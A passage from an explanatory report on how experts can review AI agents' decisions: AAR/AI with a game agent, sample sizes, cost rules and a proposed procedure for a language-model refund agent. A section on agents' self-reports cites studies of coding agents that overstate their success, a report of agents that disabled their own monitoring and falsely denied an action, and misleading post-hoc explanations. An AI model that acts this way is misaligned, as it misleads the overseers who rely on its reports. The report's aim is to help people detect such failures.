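She then looks for other problems. For most of the game, the agent rates nearly every purchase as a likely win, but from round 13 its estimates vary widely. The top two purchases in that round differ by only one Marine, yet the agent gives one a 98.7% chance of winning and the other 0.5%.

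Jane has found a failure in round 12 and evidence of a fault in round 13, but neither diagnosis is certain. To confirm that round 12 lost the game, someone would have to see what happened after a purchase in the bottom lane. Jane blames the fault in round 13 on the network that predicts the next state, but Khanna and colleagues attributed a very similar error, which they used in their experiment, to the network that estimates the chance of winning.

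The researchers based the scenario on what they found in their own agent, and it is not a user test. They wrote Jane's part knowing what there was to find, and she never wastes time on a false lead. According to XAITK's web page about the tool, *After Action Review for AI (AARfAI)*, the software works only with this game, although its developers believe the benefits would carry over to other fields.

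Jane also had an obvious place to start, because the agent had lost and its health had dropped suddenly. A caregiver whose system has given plausible advice all month has no similar sign of which decisions to review first.

### Letting software choose

Software can search an agent's record for revealing moments. One established method is HIGHLIGHTS, which Amir and Amir published in 2018 and *From Actions to Words* (2025) still used as a baseline in a user study. It measures the importance of a situation s as

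I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a),

where Q(s, a) is the future reward the agent expects if it takes action a, and the maximum and minimum are over all possible actions. If Pat's system scores its best option at 0.9 and its worst at 0.2, the importance is 0.7. HIGHLIGHTS keeps the most important situations, along with the moments just before and after each one. A variant compares each new situation with the most similar one already in the summary, which helps to avoid showing the same crisis several times. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also describes methods that summarise an agent as a set of "critical states" instead of sequences.

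The formula relies on the agent's own estimates, which may be wrong. If the agent estimated a 98% or 99% chance of winning for every option in Jane's round 12, the importance would be only about 0.01, and HIGHLIGHTS would probably leave that round out. Round 13 would score at least 0.98, so the method would lead Jane to the fault in that round but not to the round 12 decision that seems to have lost the game.

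Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, tested how the choice of moments shown to people affects their judgement. They recruited 82 people online and analysed the answers of 77. Participants watched clips of Frogger, an arcade game in which the player guides frogs across a road and then over a river by jumping on logs. Each time, they compared three players, all of them AI agents. One played well. Another could detect cars from so far away that it was overcautious on the road. The researchers had trained the third with such a heavy penalty for falling into the river that it never got across.

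The researchers chose clips in 11 ways. For example, they showed situations that an agent met often or rarely. They also showed situations in which it nearly always took the same action ("certain") or varied its choice ("uncertain"). Most summaries had four clips of about five seconds each. Participants judged how capable each agent was of reaching advanced levels and how much help it needed. The table shows how far their comparison of the three agents differed from the agents' performance in 2,000 test games each, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the greatest possible difference).

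| Clips shown | Reaching advanced levels | Needing help |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable situations | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Adverse situations | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Half favourable, half adverse | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Certain actions | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Uncertain actions | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Half certain, half uncertain | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Frequent situations | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Rare situations | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Half frequent, half rare | 0.06 | 0.06 |
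| One clip of each of the six kinds | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| One sequence from an adverse to a favourable situation | 0.12 | 0.02 |

A selection of situations could work very well for one question and badly for another. Frequent situations gave people an almost perfect idea of how far each agent could get but a poor idea of which ones needed help. Rare situations did the reverse. Adverse situations misled people on both questions, partly because they made the best agent look worse than it was.

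Combining opposite kinds of clips usually gave participants a more balanced picture of the agent, though clips of actions the agent was certain about worked slightly better alone than with clips of uncertain ones. Showing one clip of every kind worked badly, and participants were least confident in those answers. Sequeira and Gervasio suspect that the variety confused people. Participants were most confident after watching the single sequence, which also gave them a fairly accurate picture.

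None of the selections made clear what was wrong with the agent that avoided water. People thought it needed practice everywhere, when its main difficulty was jumping onto logs. The agent never crossed the river, so a simple count of crossings would have revealed the problem.

Between 36 and 50 people judged each kind of summary, so small differences in the table may not mean much. Participants also saw three agents side by side, whereas Pat has only one. Still, the results are a good reason for an assessor to know how software chose the decisions on the screen, because an expert who sees only an agent's worst moments may override it far too often.

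Some newer methods choose examples by predicting what a viewer will learn from them. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (2024) takes this approach and also describes earlier work by Qian and Unhelkar in which people could request specific demonstrations. Requests would suit domain experts well. For example, a test pilot could ask to see crosswind landings without waiting for the software to select them.

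With agents built on language models, another model can read the record first. The failed runs in *SearchAuditor* (2026) averaged 73 messages and about 65,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Claude Opus 4.6 proposed passages that might contain errors, and human annotators checked each proposal against the record before correcting or discarding it. This saves a lot of reading, but annotators may overlook errors that the model missed. The human reviewers in *Beyond Final Answers* did not see the AI judge's verdict, so that it would not influence them. An expert with limited time could use the model's suggestions for most runs and read a few without them.

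### How much can a small sample show?

Suppose an expert reviews several decisions and finds no failures. If the agent fails in a share p of all its decisions, the probability that n independent, randomly chosen decisions are all sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, a sample of this size would be free of failures less than 5% of the time.

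| Decisions reviewed, none a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Time at six minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 12 minutes |
| 7 | 35% | 42 minutes |
| 22 | 13% | 2 hours 12 minutes |
| 59 | 5% | About 6 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 30 hours |

Each student in the second AAR/AI study reviewed seven decisions. Even if those seven had been picked at random and all had been sound, the result would be compatible with an agent that fails a third of the time. With 22 decisions, a single failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 13% to about 20%.

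These figures are optimistic for most real assessments. Decisions from the same game are not independent, because one good purchase can make the next few rounds easy. Reviewing one decision from each of 22 games would be better than reviewing 22 from one game. The bound also covers only failures that the expert recognises. If the expert notices half of them, 22 apparently sound decisions are compatible with a failure rate of about 25%. An agent that gets a case right once may also get it wrong on another run.

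An overall sample can also contain very few of the cases that matter most. If a fifth of a shop's refunds are for cross-border orders, a random sample of 22 refunds will include four or five of them on average. If it includes four and all are correct, the upper bound on the error rate for cross-border refunds is 53%. A specialist who suspects that these orders are different should sample them separately.

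### Suspicious decisions and random ones

The formula does not work for hand-picked decisions, because the reason for picking a decision may also make it more or less likely to be a failure. Jane found problems in both of the decisions whose explanations she opened, but this doesn't mean the agent goes wrong in every round. If both had been sound, she still could not have calculated a bound for the others, since nobody would know how the two differed from the rest.

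But hand-picking is a much better way to find faults when the expert has useful clues. Suppose that 10 of an agent's 1,000 decisions are faulty and an expert has time to review 20. A random sample of 20 has about an 18% chance of including at least one faulty decision. Suppose also that the expert can identify 50 suspicious decisions, for instance from sudden changes in a chart, and that eight of these are faulty. Reviewing 20 of the 50 at random would find about three faulty decisions on average, with a 99% chance of finding at least one. If the clues are poor, however, the expert could spend the whole session reviewing decisions that have no faults.

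An assessment may therefore need both suspicious and random decisions. The suspicious ones help the expert understand how the agent goes wrong, and the random ones show how often it does and whether the clues have missed anything. Reviewing the random decisions can be faster, because an expert can often judge that a refund is wrong without studying the agent's explanation.

A single sample can combine random selection with extra attention to imperfect runs. *Harness-Bench* (2026), which compares the software that turns language models into agents, sampled runs for closer study this way. From each combination of model and software, the researchers normally took 20 runs with full marks and 60 without, choosing at random within each group. They also recorded each run's probability of selection, which makes it possible to correct for the extra attention to imperfect runs.

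Suppose a shop has 900 ordinary refunds and 100 suspicious ones. A specialist reviews 30 of the ordinary refunds and 20 of the suspicious ones, chosen at random within each group, and finds one failure in the first group and eight in the second. The failure rate in the sample is 9 out of 50, or 18%. But each ordinary refund in the sample represents 30 refunds and each suspicious one represents five, so the estimated total is 30 + 40 = 70 failures in 1,000, or 7%. The estimate is rough because 30 of the 70 estimated failures come from a single ordinary refund.

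### Experts as authors of tests

Even a well-chosen sample takes hours of an expert's time to review, and the developer may update the agent a week later. In *Human-on-the-Bridge*, Bousetouane (2026) proposes that experts write reusable tests before the agent runs: situations likely to expose failures, scoring guidelines, and rules for checking the record of what the agent did. Software would then run the tests on every new version, and language models would score the results. Bousetouane is affiliated with ProofAgent.ai, the open-source initiative behind the testing software used in the paper, and the company ProofAI LLC supported the work.

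The proposal comes with a simple cost model. Testing becomes cheaper than having people review every run after

N* = C / (H − E − rR)

runs, where C is the cost of writing the tests, H the cost of a human review, E the cost of an automated run, r the share of runs that still need a person and R the cost of reviewing each of those. If experts spend 40 hours writing tests, a review takes 10 minutes, an automated run costs the equivalent of one minute and one run in ten needs a 10-minute review, the break-even point is 2,400 / (10 − 1 − 1) = 300 runs. The model assumes that the two methods are equally good at finding failures.

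Bousetouane tested agents for programming, financial advice and medical triage and collected 23,500 agent turns. At six minutes per turn, an expert would need more than a year of full-time work to review them all. In one test, a financial agent discussed substantive financial matters in 40 turns but made the required record of the conversation only 10 times. Once an expert has written down that requirement, software can check it reliably.

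Matters of judgement were harder to automate. The smallest marking model gave a median score of 7.76 out of 10 and the largest gave 6.27, so an agent could look better just because a more lenient model had marked it. Bousetouane acknowledges that nobody has yet compared these scores with those of human experts. The experiment also did not include a version without the expert-written material, so it does not show how much that material helped.

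Tests written in advance also cover only what the experts have already thought of. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes "criteria drift", in which people's standards for judging a language model's output change as they see more of it. Those standards may never fully settle, and people may have to rethink them when the model changes. The domain experts in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also refined and added criteria after seeing outputs. The paper raises the possibility that they were partly reacting to the particular examples they saw. If so, some of the later criteria may be less useful for new cases than the ones they replaced.

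Reviewing some decisions before writing tests seems well worth the time. Jane could hardly have predicted that one extra Marine would change the agent's estimated chance of winning from 98.7% to 0.5%. After seeing it once, she could write a test that flags any two nearly identical purchases with very different estimates. The developers who discovered the impossible rises in Nexus health also read search trees first and wrote a script afterwards.

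Experts who only write tests also don't get to predict an agent's decisions and find out where their predictions were wrong. They receive a report on the failures they anticipated, which may not prepare them to recognise a new one. Bousetouane's scheme sends people only the runs that need extra review, but they could also read a random sample of the others. If an expert read 59 of these other runs and found them all sound, the 95% upper bound on the share of such runs with a failure the expert would recognise would be about 5%.

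## Do the steps work for agents built on language models?

The AAR/AI experiments all used game-playing agents, and the assessors could usually see some of the calculation behind each move. A refund agent built on a language model gives assessors much less information. The model reads a customer's message and writes a request to a tool, such as the shop's order database. It keeps reading replies and writing requests until it tells the payment system how much to pay. Dodge and colleagues designed AAR/AI for agents that make decisions in sequence, as this one does. But it has no search tree, and it may never have evaluated any refund except the one it paid.

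The assessor instead has a trace, the record of the agent's steps, tool calls and intermediate results in one run. *From Features to Actions* (2026) argues that an explanation of such an agent has to account for this whole sequence as well as the final text. That is sensible, but traces are long, and the same request can produce a different trace on another run. The reasons a model gives for an action may also differ from what caused it.

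### The trace and the agent's own report

Agents often finish by summarising their work, and an assessor with little time may read only the summary. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared coding agents' summaries with the logs of 5,115 sessions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median summary made four claims. On average, a summary mentioned 9.4% of the actions. About a third of the claims were about outcomes, such as all tests passing, which a list of actions can seldom confirm directly. An incomplete summary is also a weak warning sign, because summaries left out only about 1.6 percentage points more of the actions where developers later changed or removed the agent's code.

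Some summaries are also wrong. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) sorted inaccurate claims into types and found that 235 of them (69.3%) overstated the success of the work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported that it was done, but it had sent the code to the wrong branch of the project, so the requested change was still missing. A refund agent would make the same mistake if it calculated the correct amount, saved the refund as a draft and told the customer the money was on its way.

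*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the episodes of misaligned behaviour. This is a share of episodes, not sessions, so it doesn't show how often agents misreport their work. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its agents had falsely denied taking an action, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

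The figures all come from programming. A refund agent's jobs are shorter and more uniform, so it might report on them more accurately, but an assessor has no good reason to assume that. At step 4 of AAR/AI, where the assessor establishes what happened, the payment system's record is a much better source than the agent's message to the customer.

### Stated reasons and actual causes

In Tug of War, the search tree recorded the agent's calculation. A language model will explain a decision when asked, but it generates the explanation as text, in the same way as its answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that the model has no separate information about how it reached that answer. Asking for an explanation may also change the decision, and the model may give a coherent but misleading rationale, for instance because it tends to tell users what they want to hear.

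In one test in *Project Ariadne* (2026), the researchers made an agent start from the premise that humans are not causing climate change, and it still reached almost the same answer as before. The paper concludes that the written reasoning was a justification added afterwards. A kinder interpretation is that the agent recovered from a false premise, as most users would want. Even so, someone who read the reasoning would have been wrong about what the answer depended on. Longer traces were no more accurate about this.

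Other evidence suggests that written reasoning can affect what an agent does. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes tests in simple grid-based worlds. When the researchers transplanted the start of a model's reasoning from one decision into another and forced the model to act at once, its action followed that reasoning. The paper also suggests that some failures happened even though the model had the information it needed. A refund specialist who finds the import duty in a trace therefore can't conclude that the agent took it into account.

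The most useful figures come from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. Earlier researchers slipped a hint into a question and checked whether the model admitted to using it, but newer models fall for such hints less often. Mayne and colleagues measured whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. For example, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. The observer then predicts the model's answer for a patient who differs in one or two respects, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is

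(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀),

where A₀ is the observer's accuracy without the explanation and A₁ the accuracy with it. If accuracy rises from 75% to 82.5%, the explanation has removed 30% of the observer's errors.

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the explanations removed 11% to 37% of the prediction errors. Explanations from a different model that had given the same answer were slightly less helpful, so a model's explanation of its own answer does seem to contain some information that another model's explanation lacks. But 5% to 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car go straight and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it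 chose to swerve.

The observers in this experiment were other language models, and the questions were single judgements that needed no tools. The benefit also varied by subject, from 6% for moral dilemmas like this one to 43% for diabetes. These results therefore don't show how far a refund specialist should believe a refund agent. But the method suggests a sensible way to use an agent's explanation. The specialist can use it to predict what the agent will do in a similar case, then run that case to check.

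Some of the observers' errors were unavoidable because the models didn't always give the same answer to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated this effect for two models by asking them the same questions many times. For one of them, Qwen3-32B, an observer who knew the model's most common answer to every question could have removed only 78% of the errors. The actual explanations removed 36%, so variation between runs accounted for some, but not most, of the errors that remained. *From Plausible to Actionable* points out that explanations can also vary between runs.

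### Finding the text behind an action

Researchers can also look for the cause of an action without asking the model. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that refunds a customer who only asked about a delayed parcel. The customer is probably pleased, so nothing looks wrong. But the agent had a stored memory of earlier refunds that earned high ratings, and this memory influenced it more than the customer's question did.

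Their method replays a run one piece at a time. After each piece, such as a tool result or a memory, it calculates how likely the model would be to take the action. The influence of piece i is

gᵢ = log p(action | pieces 1 to i) − log p(action | pieces 1 to i − 1).

If a memory raises the probability of a refund from 2% to 60%, its influence is log 30, or about 3.4. The method then removes each sentence in the most influential pieces to see whether the action becomes less likely, and tests whether that sentence alone would be enough to prompt the action.

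Qian and colleagues tried this on eight runs they constructed with Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024. About 94% of the time, the top-ranked sentence was one that all five human annotators had picked. The annotators could not see the real cause and chose the sentences that seemed most likely to have influenced the agent, so their agreement with the method shows only that its answers are plausible.

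The method also requires the model's probabilities, which an organization using a commercial agent usually can't get. As a cruder alternative, a specialist can delete the memory and run the case again.

### A graph of the completed run

A trace would be easier to assess if people could see how its steps fit together. In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built Trace2Flow, which turns a finished run into a graph. Each box is an operation, such as reading a file, and the lines show which later steps used its results. Users can open a box to see its inputs and outputs, and can rerun that step.

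The researchers recruited people who used AI agents at least weekly, and 20 of them completed the study. Each person reviewed two or three runs, some with the graph and some without it. Without the graph, they had the original prompt, a checklist of the agent's progress and the final output. Every run contained an error, either because the prompt misstated the task or because the agent didn't follow it. The researchers replayed recorded runs, so everyone who reviewed a task saw the same mistake.

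With the graph, people answered 82% of the questions about how the agent had done the task correctly, compared with 57% without it. They also judged more often that the task had gone wrong:

| Task and error | Correct without the graph | Correct with the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Screening CVs: the agent accepted a fictional place as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Sorting news: the prompt swapped the destinations of two groups of articles | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
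| Listing books: the prompt left out the list of non-fiction | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| Adding customer reviews: the agent did not filter out old ones | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| All tasks | 7 of 23 | 15 of 23 |

The graph helped most when an error changed the graph's shape. In the book task, for example, people could see two branches where there should have been three. The graph did little to expose the error in the CV, because the agent had carried out all the right steps but misjudged a place name. One person who missed that error saw three CVs and three spreadsheet entries and assumed that all was well. A recruiter who knew the region might have noticed the error at once, with or without a graph. The refund agent's suspected fault could be of either kind. If the agent never looks up the duty, the graph will be missing a step, but if it looks up the duty and misreads the policy, the graph will probably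 look normal.

How people used the evidence seems to have mattered at least as much as whether they had the graph. Those who checked only the output were right in 1 of 10 sessions, and those who checked only the graph were wrong both times. People who looked at the output and the graph separately were right in 4 of 8 sessions. Those who compared sources, for instance by checking the prompt against the output, were right in 17 of 23 sessions, including 11 of the 13 in which they had the graph. But people chose how to check, so the more careful ones may have made more comparisons, and some may have started comparing only after something looked wrong. The study doesn't show that telling people to compare sources would have the same effect.

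Every run was faulty, so someone who rejected everything would have had a perfect score. The experiment therefore can't show whether the graph leads people to reject good work, and this is unknown for AAR/AI too. Wu and colleagues also didn't compare the graph with the full trace, so some of the benefit may have come from seeing any detailed record.

Another weakness of the graph is that a language model draws it. Software checks that the boxes connect properly, but that doesn't guarantee that the graph matches the run. If the model leaves out a step, an assessor may blame the agent for skipping it. The researchers refined the tool on the same tasks they used in the study, so it may make more mistakes on other tasks.

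### Asking a language model about the agent

Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory have built tools that let people ask questions about a recorded mission. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (Gu, Siu and colleagues, 2024) describes one for Minecraft, a game in which players collect and place blocks. A person and an AI agent have 15 minutes to build a house together. Afterwards, the After-Action Explanation tool shows the person synchronised videos from both points of view, with the agent's decision points marked. The person can pause the videos and type a question to GPT-4, such as why the agent kept chopping wood when the pair already had enough for the house.

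GPT-4 receives a description of the mission, a log of events and the time at which the person paused, but not the video, so its answers can only be as good as the log. One of the two agents that Gu and colleagues provide follows a decision tree, and the log records which branch was active at each event, so GPT-4 can look up the actual reason for that agent's behaviour. The other agent is built on a language model, and the software saves its conversation with the player. GPT-4 would have to guess at that agent's reasons or repeat what the agent had said.

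Gu and colleagues planned an experiment in which people would play three times, with or without the tool between games. The researchers would disturb the agent's perception, decisions or actions and see whether people could work out why it was behaving oddly. That would be a good test, but the paper reports no results. It cites earlier research in which people preferred a language model's explanations of a robot to rule-based ones, and another study in which a language model's explanations of a robot's logs were clear but not consistently accurate. These findings suggest that people may like an explanation that is wrong.

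The same project led to ARCADE, an assistant for US Air Force pilots who fly with uncrewed jets. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, pilots will be able to question an aircraft's mission data as if the autonomous agent were in the debriefing room. Jeff Groll, a former fighter pilot on the team, says that pilots could find the answers in the raw data themselves, but that a debriefing can involve dozens of questions. The laboratory has given a prototype to an Air Force unit for users to test and has not reported how well it worked. Andrew Heier, who leads the programme, acknowledges that hallucination (inventing things) and bias affect ARCADE, as they do public language models. He says that the team has made advances on both problems, but the laboratory doesn't describe those advances.

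The image of the agent sitting in the room is a little misleading, because ARCADE is a separate system that reads the data and works out an answer. By contrast, a pilot who asks a human wingman why they turned left is asking the person who made the turn. ARCADE can misread a correct record or repeat a false one. If such a tool answered 95% of questions correctly, it would give one or two wrong answers on average in a debriefing with 30 questions. The chance of at least one would be about 79%, and any wrong answer would probably sound like the correct ones.

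A reasonable precaution is to have the tool link each answer to the log entry it is based on. Assessors should also write down their own account before they ask the tool anything. The published descriptions of the two tools don't require this, so a facilitator would have to add it.

### One refund in seven steps

Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of AAR/AI with an agent built on a language model, so what follows is mostly a proposal. Suppose a customer in Norway paid a shop €120 for a jacket and €30 for import duty, then returned the jacket unworn. The shop's policy is to refund any duty it collected itself. The agent refunded €120.

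1. **Define the rules.** The facilitator explains the refund policy, the agent's tools and how to read a trace. The session uses a copy of the payment system, so nobody pays the customer twice.
2. **Explain the agent's objectives.** The agent should pay what the policy allows. An agent that aimed for high customer ratings might reasonably pay more.
3. **Say what should happen.** The specialist reads the request and the order but not the agent's answer. They write that the refund should be €150 and, separately, that they expect the agent to forget the duty.
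4. **Say what happened.** The payment record shows €120. The agent's message to the customer calls this a full refund, which the specialist notes under "bad".
5. **Say why.** The specialist reads the trace and sees that a colleague had entered the duty in a free-text note, not in the main order record. They write that the agent probably missed the note. Only then do they open the agent's explanation, which states that the policy excludes customs charges.
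6. **Formalise learning on this decision.** The specialist would not let the agent make this decision. They must also say whether they would let it handle the whole category, and what the category is. It could be all cross-border returns, all orders with duty or only orders with the duty in a note.
7. **Formalise learning overall.** After several cases, the specialist describes the circumstances in which the agent is likely to go wrong.

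At step 5, the specialist has two competing explanations and no search tree to show which is correct. According to the policy document, duty is refundable, so the agent's stated reason is false, but the agent might still have believed it and acted on it. The tool results show that the database returned the note to the agent, but not whether the agent used it.

Next, the facilitator reruns the unchanged case five times. If the agent omits the duty every time, the error is unlikely to be due to chance, because an agent that included the duty half the time would omit it in all five runs in only about 3% of such tests. If it pays €150 in two of the five runs, the specialist cannot tell from the order which refunds are wrong.

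The facilitator can then move the duty from the note to the main record and run the case five more times. If the agent left the duty out because it interpreted the policy as excluding customs charges, this would make no difference. If it now pays €150 every time, it was almost certainly overlooking the note, and its explanation was wrong. If the move had no effect and five of the ten runs happened to include the duty, the chance that all five would be runs of the changed version is 1 in 252. The specialist can then try the same change on two or three other orders before drawing a conclusion about notes in general.

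These checks replace the search tree. In Tug of War, a player could read the agent's prediction and see that it was impossible. With the checks, the specialist has to make the prediction and test it, which takes more work but doesn't depend on the agent describing itself accurately.

The evidence for the parts of this procedure varies:

| Part | Evidence with language models |
|---|---|
| Predicting the decision first (step 3) | None found. This part is a proposal. |
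| Using tool records instead of the agent's report (step 4) | Coding agents' reports are incomplete and sometimes wrong. Whether assessors do better with the records is untested. |
| Viewing a graph of the run (step 5) | Wu and colleagues found a benefit with 20 people, but all the runs were faulty. |
| Comparing several sources (step 5) | It went with better judgements in the same study, where people chose for themselves whether to do it. |
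| Testing the agent's explanation on a similar case (step 5) | Mayne and colleagues tested explanations this way with models as observers, not people. |
| Changing or removing text to find a cause (step 5) | Qian and colleagues tried it on eight constructed runs, without assessors. |
| Repeating the run (step 5) | Agents do vary between runs. Whether repeats improve assessors' judgements is untested. |
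| Judging the decision, its category and the whole session (steps 6 and 7) | None found. This part is a proposal. |

### When to assess the agent again

The specialist's conclusions apply to the version of the agent that was assessed. A new version might read the notes and fail at something else, and its explanations might be more or less reliable. In the tests by Mayne and colleagues, 8.8% of the explanations from Claude Haiku 4.5 were highly misleading, compared with 6.4% from the larger Claude Opus 4.5. With Gemini 3, the rate was lower for the smaller Flash model (5.8%) than for Pro (7.8%). These tests compared models of the same generation rather than successive versions of one model, so they support reassessment only indirectly. But a shop that switches to a bigger model can't assume that it will give better explanations.

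The shop could save the cases the specialist reviewed, along with the correct refunds, and have software run each case several times on every new version instead of repeating the whole assessment. The graduate students in *Self-Regression-Test* judged updates more accurately when they had automated test results, which is some support for starting this way.

The software should compare how the agent reached each refund as well as the amount. Suppose the old version always opened the current policy before paying, and the new one pays the same sums without opening it. Every saved case would pass if the software compared only the amounts, but the new version may be relying on memory of the policy and would then make mistakes when the shop changes it.

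If the amounts and the important steps are the same, the specialist could read a few new runs and keep the earlier conclusions. If some differ, the specialist could repeat steps 3 to 6 for those cases and a few similar ones. A fresh assessment makes sense when the shop replaces the underlying model, gives the agent a new tool or lets it handle a new kind of refund, because the saved cases may not reveal the new faults. Nobody seems to have tested where these thresholds should lie.

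Small changes to the instructions also need checking. Two of the four errors in the study by Wu and colleagues came from the wording of the prompt, which the agent followed faithfully. An agent with a memory can change even when nobody has updated anything. If the refund agent stores its customer ratings, a run of grateful messages in December could make it more generous by January. A shop that reassesses its agent only when the developer announces a new version would miss this, so it should also rerun the saved cases at regular intervals, with the agent's current memory in place.

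## How do findings become a rule for relying on the agent?

At step 6 of AAR/AI, the assessor says whether they would let the agent make this decision, and whether they would let it make this category of decisions. The second question is much harder because the assessor has to say what the category is.

One student in Study One called the agent's purchase of Banelings in both lanes "a really good decision" because it had led to damage to the enemy's Nexus. Dodge and colleagues count this as an evaluation, but we can't tell from it when buying Banelings would be good again. Similarly, the refund specialist in the last example knew that the agent had left out import duty recorded in a free-text note, but not which other orders this would affect.

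### From faults to conditions

AAR/AI ends with the assessor's answers and has no step for turning them into a written rule. The steps below are therefore a proposal that borrows ideas from related research.

The specialist could first sort the index cards by fault. Three refunds that were short by different amounts may all have left out the duty, while a fourth may have used the wrong exchange rate.

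Each group then needs a description that staff can apply before the agent acts. For example, staff can use "the duty is in a free-text note" to decide which orders to keep away from the agent, whereas "the agent misread the note" may describe the fault accurately but doesn't help them identify those orders in advance. Labels such as "overestimation of ability", which was associated with high scores in the controlled experiment, would also need to be rewritten as descriptions staff can apply beforehand.

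The first description will often be too broad or too narrow. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, correct this with software that finds a group of similar cases in which people should either use or ignore an AI's advice. A language model describes the group. The software then looks for a case outside the group that fits the description and a case inside it that fits badly, and the model revises the description. In one example, the model first described a group of road images as highways at night in various kinds of weather. That description matched a busy city street at night too closely, so the final version specified a clear, uncongested highway. The refund specialist can do the same by hand, looking for orders that the agent refunded correctly even though the duty was in a note, and orders on which it left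 out the duty even though there was no such note.

Some conditions are accurate but not worth including. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, propose two measures for choosing among them:

coverage = errors in the group / all errors

error ratio = errors in the group / correct decisions in the group

In the shop's 1,000 test cases, the agent was wrong on 3% of domestic orders and 28% of cross-border ones. Suppose the shop then divides the cross-border orders into smaller groups.

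| Group | Orders | Wrong | Error rate | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic | 800 | 24 | 3% | 30% | 0.03 |
| Cross-border, duty in a note | 50 | 40 | 80% | 50% | 4.00 |
| Cross-border, part of the order returned, no such note | 50 | 10 | 20% | 12.5% | 0.25 |
| Other cross-border | 100 | 6 | 6% | 7.5% | 0.06 |

Domestic orders account for 30% of the errors, but a warning about them would be a false alarm 97 times in 100. The note condition covers half of all errors, and most of the orders it covers are errors. A condition for all cross-border orders would cover 70% of errors, but its error ratio would be only 0.39 because it would also include 144 orders that the agent refunded correctly.

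Stringham and colleagues used a minimum error ratio of 0.5, at which the AI is wrong in one case out of three, and they stress that the right minimum depends on the stakes. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 had five groups above that level, which together covered 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had one such group, which covered 11.2% of its errors. Both models are old, but if this pattern holds for newer ones, a short list of conditions will cover a smaller share of the errors as agents improve.

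### What each outcome costs

A reliance rule gives each condition one of three outcomes: the agent acts alone, it acts after a person has checked its decision, or nobody uses it. Mozannar and colleagues have three similar options (use the AI's decision, collaborate with the AI or ignore it), but they tested only using and ignoring. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Liao and colleagues (2022) had people write rules for when to trust a model that moderates online comments, and found the approach promising. They designed it for fairly low-stakes decisions that are too numerous for people to review one at a time. Refund decisions also tend to be numerous and fairly low-stakes.

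Whether a check is worthwhile depends on its cost, c, the cost of an error, L, the agent's error rate, p, and the share of errors that the check catches, k. A check pays for itself when

p > c / (kL).

Suppose a check costs the shop $4 and a wrong refund costs it $60. If checks catch every error, checking saves money when the error rate is above 4/60, or 6.7%. If checks catch only 60% of errors, the error rate has to be above 4/(0.6 × 60), or 11.1%.

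Domestic orders have an error rate of 3%, so even a perfect check saves only $1.80 on average, less than half its cost. Cross-border orders have an error rate of 28%, so a perfect check saves $16.80 on average and a 60% check saves $10.08. By either threshold, only the cross-border orders are worth checking.

The agent's average error rate of 8% falls between the two thresholds. A manager who knew only the average would check every order if the checks were perfect and none if they caught 60% of errors. Either policy would be much more expensive than checking by destination:

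| Cost of checks and errors for 1,000 orders | Perfect checks | Checks that catch 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | $4,800 | $4,800 |
| Check everything | $4,000 | $5,920 |
| Check cross-border orders only | $2,240 | $3,584 |

To decide when not to use the agent at all, the shop also needs to know the cost of doing the work without it. Suppose a specialist needs $10 worth of time to work out a refund from scratch and always gets it right. With 60% checks, an order that the agent handles and a person checks costs $4 + $24p on average, counting the errors that slip through. Doing the work by hand is cheaper when p is above 25%. The shop can now write its rule:

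| Condition | Rule | Average cost per order |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic | Agent acts alone | $1.80 |
| Cross-border, duty in a note | Do not use the agent | $10.00 |
| Cross-border, part of the order returned, no such note | Agent acts after a check | $8.80 |
| Other cross-border | Agent acts alone | $3.60 |

For 1,000 orders this comes to $2,740, compared with $3,440 if specialists did every cross-border refund by hand. The more specific conditions save money mainly because they let the agent handle 100 ordinary cross-border orders that would otherwise go to specialists.

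The agent got 10 out of 50 partial returns wrong, but with so few cases the true error rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 34%. Any of the three outcomes could therefore be the cheapest for partial returns, so the specialist should treat the rule for them as provisional.

Pat can't assign a monetary value to missing a grandparent's fall, but the same reasoning applies. A phone call takes a few minutes and a missed emergency could be fatal, so Pat should call to check even if the advice to wait is very rarely wrong.

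A rule also has to cover cases that fit two conditions or none. Mozannar and colleagues' system settles overlaps by majority vote and leaves unmatched cases to the person's usual judgement. A shop might prefer to apply the stricter of two conditions and check any kind of order the specialist has not yet assessed.

### Do people who find faults rely on the agent better?

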